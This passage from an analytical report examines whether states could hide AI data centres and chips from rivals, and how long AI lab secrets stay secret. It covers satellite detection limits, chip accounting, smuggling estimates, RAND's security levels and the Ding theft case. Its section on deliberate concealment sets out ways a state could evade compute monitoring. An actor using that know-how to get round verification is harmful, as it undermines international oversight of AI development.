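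Horinger is a better test of what a foreign observer can learn, because China is much less open about its data centres. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing there to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025. Its evidence that buildings were running included coloured smears over the cooling fans and, at one building, parked cars. The smears appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so it records a turning fan in several positions. Epoch AI could also tell that one of the site's three zones didn't have enough cooling for AI work.

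But Huawei wasn't trying to hide Horinger. The land clearing began after an official ceremony, and the local government later announced that a building was complete, so analysts knew where to point the satellite.

### How small a site has to be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre must be before these methods stop working. They compare sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them.

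| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual the cooling looks | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

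At the largest of these sizes, a small building with a lot of cooling stands out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual enough to attract attention. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass for a hotel's, and an entire facility with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

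Electricity records show that a data centre draws a steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so a steady 10 MW load doesn't by itself show that a site is used for AI. A 0.1 MW load is even harder to identify, because the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. A rival government usually can't get the records without the utility's cooperation.

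Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are still mostly detectable at about 10 MW, but much harder to detect below that. Their main empirical evidence is Joshua Clymer's classifier, which uses satellite images to predict whether a building is a data centre. It identified every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

With only four sites, a classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where recognition fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They say it shows that a 10 MW site can be detected, but not how small a site could be and still be found, particularly by an intelligence agency.

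Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. Even if it wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand, a search through 500,000 large buildings would produce 500 false alarms to investigate.

People who look for sites are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that even these may be impossible to find from imagery alone unless the analyst already knows where to look. Epoch AI says that many sites under 100 MW could be missing from its map, which covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves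 out those that opened before 2024.

None of this helps hide a frontier site. Colossus 2 has about 95 times the power of the 10 MW threshold, and Horinger has 17 times. Amazon's New Carlisle site has since overtaken Colossus 2, with 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the most important sites are getting easier to see.

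A fixed amount of computing, on the other hand, is getting easier to hide. A site's visibility to satellites depends on its heat, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6x a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown much faster, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, a site just small enough to escape notice will hold more computing power every year but fall further behind the largest sites.

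### Secrecy from the neighbours

American developers often try to keep new sites quiet. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes how large technology companies ask land sellers and public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which limit what they can say about a project. After one landowner in Mason County turned the buyers down, five months passed before local officials said at a public meeting that a data centre developer was scouting the county.

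Some companies keep a site's location secret even after work begins. 3DTested's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* reports that Applied Digital, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, broke ground on a 430 MW facility in the southern United States without revealing exactly where. Its chief executive said he was protecting the small town nearby. The facility would be almost as large as the fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list, DayOne's 473 MW Nusajaya data centre in Malaysia.

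This can keep residents from finding out for months, but satellite images still show the cleared land. In another case, Epoch AI started with only a newspaper report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared ground, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana.

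Non-disclosure agreements hinder public researchers, who rely on news and permits to find sites. An intelligence service with its own satellites and informants needs those sources less. Public researchers would have the most trouble in a country that publishes no permits and controls the press, although even in China large projects tend to become known early. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report on a site of roughly 1,000 MW at Ulanqab. The news came from people familiar with the project, more than a year before the site might begin partial operation.

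### Deliberate concealment

So far the builders have done no more than keep quiet. A state determined to hide a data centre would do more, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

A site at the upper end of this range would be useful. Berg and Ho estimate that training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 operations. If the chips achieved 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do the same training in about two months. One with 10,000 would need about 19 months, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Even the larger site would have about 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

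The simplest way to disguise an AI data centre is probably to pass it off as another large user of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 MW, and a mine has much the same steady load as an AI site. An ordinary data centre would be an even closer match. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Such a disguise gives observers an innocent explanation for the building they see, although unusually heavy cooling could still expose the site, as it did in two of the three zones at Horinger.

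A state can also generate the power on site, so that no utility has a record of it. Gas turbines are a poor choice because outsiders can count them from the air, as they did at Colossus. Scher and Thiergart point to naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, each with an electrical output of tens of megawatts or more. They think it would be hard but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts of covert power. The chips would still produce the same amount of heat, whatever the source of the electricity.

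Putting the site underground hides the building and the racks, but the digging is visible while it lasts, and the site still has to release its heat somewhere. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from the cooling machinery, but only from close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than searching a country. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, dampening the vibrations could also defeat the sensors. Thermal cameras on satellites might work better. The Federation of American Scientists study mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but leaves its use on data centres to future research.

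Scher and Thiergart worry more about many small sites than about one large one. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of these clusters would have as many chips as a single site with 100,000. Google had already trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training over slower connections. A state that wanted secrecy might pay, say, 30% more to get it.

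Splitting a project up also creates more sites for a rival to discover. If each of the 20 clusters had an independent 10% chance of being found, a rival would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That would not necessarily expose the other 19, but it could prompt a much more intensive search. The sites would also need staff, deliveries and communications links, which would give informants and hackers more opportunities.

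There is very little evidence on how well any of this would work. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated and say their estimate is highly uncertain. Lists of known data centres can't show whether concealment works, because they omit successfully hidden sites. At most, they show that companies that aren't hiding are easy to find. The conclusion that a state could hide 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable engineering judgement, but nobody has published a test of it.

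### The complex outside Beijing

A large construction site near Beijing shows how little imagery can reveal about a building's purpose. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* reports that the Financial Times published satellite images of the roughly 1,500-acre site on 30 January 2025. According to NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon*, the site is 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing, construction began in mid-2024, and the images show deep holes in the ground.

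American intelligence officials told the newspaper they thought the complex was a wartime command centre. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, who saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" connected by passageways. A former intelligence official quoted in Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* expected the complex to replace a Cold War command centre. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details. Notices at the site warned against photography and drones.

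A speculative post by bedwards, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argues that the complex could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. The post points out that a military headquarters would justify heavy security, that the site has plenty of room, and that part of it seems to be underground.

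All three observations are also true of a command bunker, so they don't favour either explanation. Evidence favours the data centre only if it would be less likely at an ordinary military headquarters than at a data centre. Even a substation, backup generators and some cooling equipment would be weak evidence, since a wartime command centre also needs reliable power and computers.

The suspicion is also hard to disprove because the site is so large. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up about 2,000 square metres, or 0.03% of the 1,500 acres. A facility ten times that size would take up about 0.3%.

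Outsiders have learned from the images where the complex is, how big it is and roughly when work on it began. A very large data centre would be more plausible if the images showed far more cooling or power equipment than a command centre could need. A smaller one could remain hidden among the military buildings. A rival would probably need a source inside the complex to find it, or evidence that large numbers of AI chips had gone there.

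## Accounting for chips and what they are used for

The other way to look for hidden compute is to take the number of AI chips manufacturers have made and subtract those whose buyers are known. The remainder is how many are left for anyone to hide. Unlike a satellite search, this method doesn't depend on the size of a site, because a chip in a warehouse counts the same as one in the world's largest data centre.

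### From the factory to the owner

Counting chips is practical because very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the supply of logic wafers (the silicon discs that carry the computing circuits), high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging step that joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic and controls nearly all of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today.

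Epoch AI estimates the number of finished chips mainly from sellers' revenues and prices. It separately estimates the supply of components. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by the price of a wafer, then scales the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the market. Factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships, so the calculation has to allow for the delay. In principle, a large batch of unreported chips would leave a gap between the components supplied and the components used in known chips. Memory and packaging are probably better guides than advanced logic, because phones use advanced logic too.

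Memory supply also limits how many AI chips China can make for itself. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An observer can therefore estimate an upper limit on Huawei's production without seeing inside its factories.

The buyers are few as well, and the largest are listed companies that publish accounts. Nvidia said that its top five customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them and checks the result against their capital spending. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 at the end of 2024 but published only its power capacity for 2025, so Epoch AI estimated the additions from the power figures. At typical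 rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. A Chinese intelligence service could make the same calculations from China.

### What is left over

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to draw up a balance for the whole world:

| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total made | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
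| Attributed to Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

The units described as chips are H100-equivalents in the underlying data. The totals agree with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25% of the world's compute and Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025.

The 3.36 million in the last row aren't necessarily hard to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding about 850,000 for CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI gives 15.7 million. So the "traced" chips seem to be those of the seven companies that Epoch AI lists individually, and the last row seems to be everyone else outside China. That group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and many projects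 that governments outside the United States have promoted. It also includes Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data records a correction in April 2026, after a mistake in handling Oracle's chips had inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire quantity that might be hidden. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip sales had cut the estimate for one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, because Amazon had published better figures. A covert site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 0.5% of the world total,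 too little to detect amid errors of this size.

The limit also covers only chips without a known owner, and a government can hide chips that its companies bought openly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns compute, but not where it is. If Beijing ordered a Chinese cloud company to move its servers to a military site, the dataset would still list the chips under the same owner. For a covert state project in China, the safer upper limit is the country's whole stock of chips.

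Counting chips is separate from locating them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, so Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI compute. The technology news site TechSpot misreported the 15% as the share in a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities, which would mean that researchers had located the other 85%. Koopmanschap and Barten read the figure correctly but apply it to the later total of 20.2 million, of which 2.5 million is 12%. Epoch AI has since raised its coverage to almost half.

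### Chips that disappear in trade

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met part of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute. These smuggled chips are in addition to the 1.12 million in the balance, which covers only official purchases and Chinese-made chips.

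The study bases its estimate on evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collects indictments and press investigations about chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

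Most of these allegations are still unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, many smugglers presumably went unnoticed. In simplified form, the calculation is:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that came to light

If half of the 282,000 arrived, and the known cases were a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be about 560,000. The study's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this end of the trade. The same formula would give 1.4 million if the known cases were only 10% of all smuggling, and about 180,000 if they were 80%.

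Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It reasons that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The study gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

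At the Chinese end, the study multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It can do this because selling the chips is legal inside China and dealers need to attract customers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for companies that arranged their own imports. The median estimate for this end is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

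Averaging the two simulations produces the published figure and narrows the range. This narrowing is justified only if the simulations' errors are independent, but both rely partly on the same press reports. Agreement with earlier estimates isn't strong confirmation either, because the analyst Aqib Zakaria's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents extends a 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist, whose method Epoch AI also follows for the resale market.

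Even the low end of the range is hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents exported against the wishes of the American government, which controls their sale. Once a server leaves the assembler, Nvidia and the government can easily lose track of it. The whole trade is harder to hide than a single shipment, since outsiders could still estimate the total to within a factor of two or three of the median.

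Smuggled chips don't have to end up in secret data centres. One buyer, a Chinese appliance maker, placed a $120 million order so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. But 660,000 H100-equivalents could fill 66 sites of 10,000 each, the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable.

Smuggling also affects estimates of the national lead. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's official stock gives 1.78 million H100-equivalents, which raises its share of the world total from 5.5% to 8.8%. At the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year in effective compute, an analyst who left out the smuggled chips would overestimate the American lead by about two months. Across the study's whole range, the error would be one to four months. Both error estimates assume that smuggled chips reach China's leading developers in the same proportion as official ones,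 which nobody has established.

### Who uses a known site, and for what

Someone who finds a data centre and identifies the owner of its chips may still not know who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely, for example through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret.

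Estimates of use are less certain than estimates of ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.6 million. The median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to 6.1 million, or about 30% of all the compute in the balance. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. OpenAI's use is easier to estimate because it has published its power capacity for three years running, which a covert project wouldn't do.

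A data centre's tenants can also change without any building work. SpaceX now rents out some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. An observer who still attributed all of it to SpaceX's own models would overestimate SpaceX's compute and underestimate Anthropic's and Google's.

It is even harder to see what the chips are used for. The same chips can run experiments, train a model or answer customers' questions, and satellite estimates of cooling measure only how much computing a site could support. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. If that split still held in December, about 870,000 H100-equivalents would have been used for research and development. The final training run of any one model would have used much less, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024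 went to experiments. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review for checking how chips are used rely on measures such as monitoring network traffic or rerunning a declared training job, neither of which a rival can do without access to the site.

A developer can announce a model publicly without revealing how the chips behind it were used. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had been used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the expensive first stage and much lighter work afterwards, and that Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage had used its chips. The stage matters a great deal for judging China's dependence on American hardware, but it can't be determined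 by counting Ascend chips.

### Work spread over several sites or rented abroad

Analysts can't tell from imagery whether separate buildings are working together. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one data centre, but notes that they may not share a network. An analyst who adds up the buildings on a campus may therefore count several smaller clusters as one large one. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and treat distant sites as separate when they are jointly training one model, as Google's did for Gemini. A national chip count includes all of these chips but doesn't show whether anyone has combined them, which matters because much of the gain in capability comes from concentrating compute in one project.

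Renting abroad makes it harder to count the chips each country uses. Chinese companies reportedly use advanced American chips through data centres outside China, which American export controls still allowed in early 2026. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Any chips ByteDance rents from Oracle count as Oracle's, and they appear in neither China's official total nor the smuggling estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has encouraged the use of foreign sites by telling domestic technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

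A Chinese developer can therefore have more compute than a count of chips in China suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses rented compute without looking into cloud companies' operations, for example through rules requiring them to verify their customers. The article acknowledges that the government may have a secret estimate.

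A foreign cloud would be a risky place to run a covert state project, though. The provider knows who pays the bill, or at least which front company does, and can cut off access at any time. Foreign rental is more useful to a commercial laboratory that wants extra capacity and doesn't mind if the provider knows.

### From capacity to capability

A national chip total is most useful for showing what a country could not have done. Suppose China had 1.78 million H100-equivalents, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, and used all of them for one training run at 40% of rated speed. In 100 days they could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations, 30 times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3. A rumour that China had secretly trained a model with 10^29 operations would be hard to believe, because the training would have occupied the entire stock for more than two years.

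No country would use its chips like this, because it would have to shut down all its other AI services and find a way to link hardware in hundreds of places. If one project had a tenth of the chips, it could perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations in the same time, about three times the Grok 3 figure. The ceiling is about twice as high under the high estimate of smuggling as under the low one. The share of chips that goes to one project can change the result by a factor of ten or more, and production data don't include that share. Compute rented abroad would raise the ceiling by an unknown amount.

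Estimating capability from the number of operations adds another large error. An analyst who ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 by training compute alone would have missed that they perform about equally well. An analyst can just as easily overestimate capability. A country with enough chips for a frontier model may be using them to recommend videos, or may have spent months on a training run that failed. To find out what a rival has built, an observer needs access to the model or to people who have worked on it.

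## Judging how long an algorithmic insight stays secret

A country's algorithmic insights are harder to see than its chips, which sit in buildings that outsiders can find and count. But the people who know the insights talk to each other, write things down and change jobs, so few insights will stay secret forever. Someone judging a lead has to estimate how long each one will stay secret, which can be anything from a few weeks to many years.

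### What makes an insight hard to keep

In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exclude raw datasets, model weights and methods everyone already knows.

Algorithmic insights can be grouped by the stage at which a developer uses them. Pre-training and training-time insights include new network designs, ways of keeping training stable, and rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or get better answers out of it, for example by having it write out intermediate steps. The stage affects who can use a stolen insight. Even a small team could apply a post-training or deployment method to a model it had downloaded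 for free, but a better way to pre-train is of little use to anyone without a large cluster.

The study then describes six properties of an insight. Four of them affect how hard it is to guard:

- Size: how much information it contains.
- Access: how many people need it to do their jobs.
- Medium: where it exists, whether in code, documents, slides or memory.
- Observability: whether outsiders can infer it from how a product behaves.

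The other two affect how much a rival would want the insight. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

Two examples show how much these properties can differ. The first is gradient clipping, which the study lists among its training-time insights. At each step of training, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make to the weights. Now and then the gradient is enormous, and a single step can ruin a model that has been training for weeks. Clipping sets a limit c on the gradient's length:

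if |g| > c, replace g with c × g / |g|

The trick shortens the step without changing its direction, and it takes about two lines of code. It has been public for more than a decade, but it is a good model of a very small secret. The second example is a company's complete training pipeline, which has tens of thousands of lines of code.

| Property | Two-line trick | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
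| Size | One person can remember it and explain it in a minute | Nobody can recite it, so a thief needs the files |
| Access | Anyone who reads the training code | Many engineers know a part, few know the whole |
| Medium | Memory, a chat message, a whiteboard, two lines of code | Code, settings, manuals and its builders' experience |
| Observability | Almost none, since the finished model shows no obvious trace | Slight: outsiders see good models but not what made them good |
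| Transferability | High, because it works on almost any neural network | Lower, because it fits one company's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Short if other developers run into the same problem | Long for the whole, though parts soon go out of date |

An insight that takes 50,000 lines of code to implement is too large to leak through conversation, but the code is easy to copy. At 40 characters a line, it takes up two megabytes, less than many phone photos. The main threats to such a pipeline are therefore intruders and employees who upload files, whereas anyone who has seen a two-line trick could repeat it.

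Many algorithmic insights exist in several forms at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match each type of insight with its own set of protections.

### How insights get out

The study's main evidence comes from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. They judged which attackers could use each method of stealing an insight, and how well defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually and searched the literature for real cases.

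The resulting list has 44 ways an insight can be lost, in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The other six are new, and most work because a person can see, hear or remember an insight. The six include elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards the information they want, and shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen.

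The experts consistently ranked human sources as the greatest threat, including people who are bribed or blackmailed, planted job candidates, and employees who unknowingly say too much at a conference. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit a careless former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is extremely valuable and very compact. A developer therefore can't assume that its most important secrets will be large files that are easy to protect.

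These are judgements about what attackers could do. Nobody has published a count of actual leaks. Three of the panel's members specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. A panel of AI researchers might have said more about how often a leaked idea is useful to the person who hears it.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so the table lists only examples of what each one adds.

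| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection, protection of key devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no research on personal devices |
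| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated sites, cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that one could plausibly claim the top level would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

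The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The study illustrates this with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe gives her a summary. At level 3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and she has signed a separate non-disclosure agreement for her own compartment. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people inside a secure area prepare her summary, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it out on a storage device.

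At level 5, an intruder who broke into Dr Chen's computer would learn very little about the recipe. But Dr Chen would also wait much longer for an answer, and she couldn't ask a follow-up question over lunch. The compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels, which are mostly ordinary good practice, but disagreed about the top ones. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against a state. The wider argument was over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the productivity that strong security would sacrifice. Neither side denied that this loss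 would be large, and even those who emphasised it mostly accepted that the threat was real.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that strict security at AI laboratories is worth the slowdown it causes. A 10% slowdown may hurt a single laboratory, which has competitors at home. But he says the country is clearly better off if American algorithmic progress continues at 90% speed and stays secret than if rivals steal everything at once and leave it with no advantage.

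Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, comes to a similar conclusion but limits it to high-risk models and the methods for building them, which he would treat as state secrets held by vetted staff. He would leave low-risk models alone. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, so he does not favor classification in general.

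The real choice is somewhere between the two extremes Aschenbrenner assumes, that everything leaks without a crackdown and nothing leaks with one. Secrecy lengthens the lead only if it slows the rival by more than it slows the leader, and nobody has measured either effect for AI. If secrecy slows the leading country by 10%, that country loses 1.2 months of progress a year. At 30%, it loses 3.6 months a year, enough to use up a seven-month lead in about two years if the rival keeps its own pace.

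The decision also has to come before the need is obvious, because isolated sites and enough researchers with security clearances can take years to arrange. By then, some of the insights they were meant to protect will be out of date.

### The Google engineer

Leaks and thefts end a secret directly, because a rival gets the insight from someone who has it. The best-documented case in AI is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer hired in 2019.

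According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded the 2,000-odd pages of Google documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

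On 20 August the judge threw out half of that verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, found insufficient evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the seven trade-secret convictions remain, although Ding is appealing. The American government still treats the matter as a foreign threat. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that Washington imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

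The case is therefore better evidence of what one ambitious employee can do than of Chinese state espionage. In the RAND study's terms, it was a level 3 problem. Ding didn't need to break in, because his job gave him access. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury didn't accept this as a defence, but if the claim is true, it reflects poorly on Google's security, because every person with access is another possible source of a leak.

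Ding took secrets of the large kind, in files that described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. He told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. The defence said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the material commercially, so the case shows that these secrets can leave a company, but not how much they help whoever gets them.

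The punishment was also light compared with what a rival might pay. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

### People who change employers

Ding's uploads left a record for investigators to find, but a researcher who takes a new job usually leaves none and may break no rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many former employees won't recognise that something they know is a proprietary insight. Non-disclosure agreements and exit interviews can remind them, but they still take what they remember with them.

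Even knowledge of failures is valuable. A researcher who remembers that their old laboratory spent four months on an approach that didn't work can save a new employer that time without revealing any technique the old laboratory uses.

Most researchers who change jobs move to another company in the same country. These moves don't immediately reduce the national lead, but they increase the number of people and companies that hold each secret, which gives a foreign rival more possible sources. Some researchers do move from American to Chinese companies. In 2025, ByteDance recruited a senior Google researcher to lead work on its models, and Tencent appointed a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist. Nobody has publicly accused either researcher of taking anything confidential, and their skill and experience alone would make them worth hiring.

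*Situational Awareness* warns that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who carries the important secrets in their head. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to such secrets, but that only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a particular breakthrough. He proposes restricting the details to those dozens and watching them closely. He cites trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

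The comparison with trading firms is encouraging but imperfect. A trading firm can often make money from a strategy that only a small team understands, but a training technique has to go into code that many engineers run, test and repair. Trading firms also mostly have to keep secrets from other firms, while a country with an AI lead has to keep them from foreign intelligence services too.

### AI tools that can read the code

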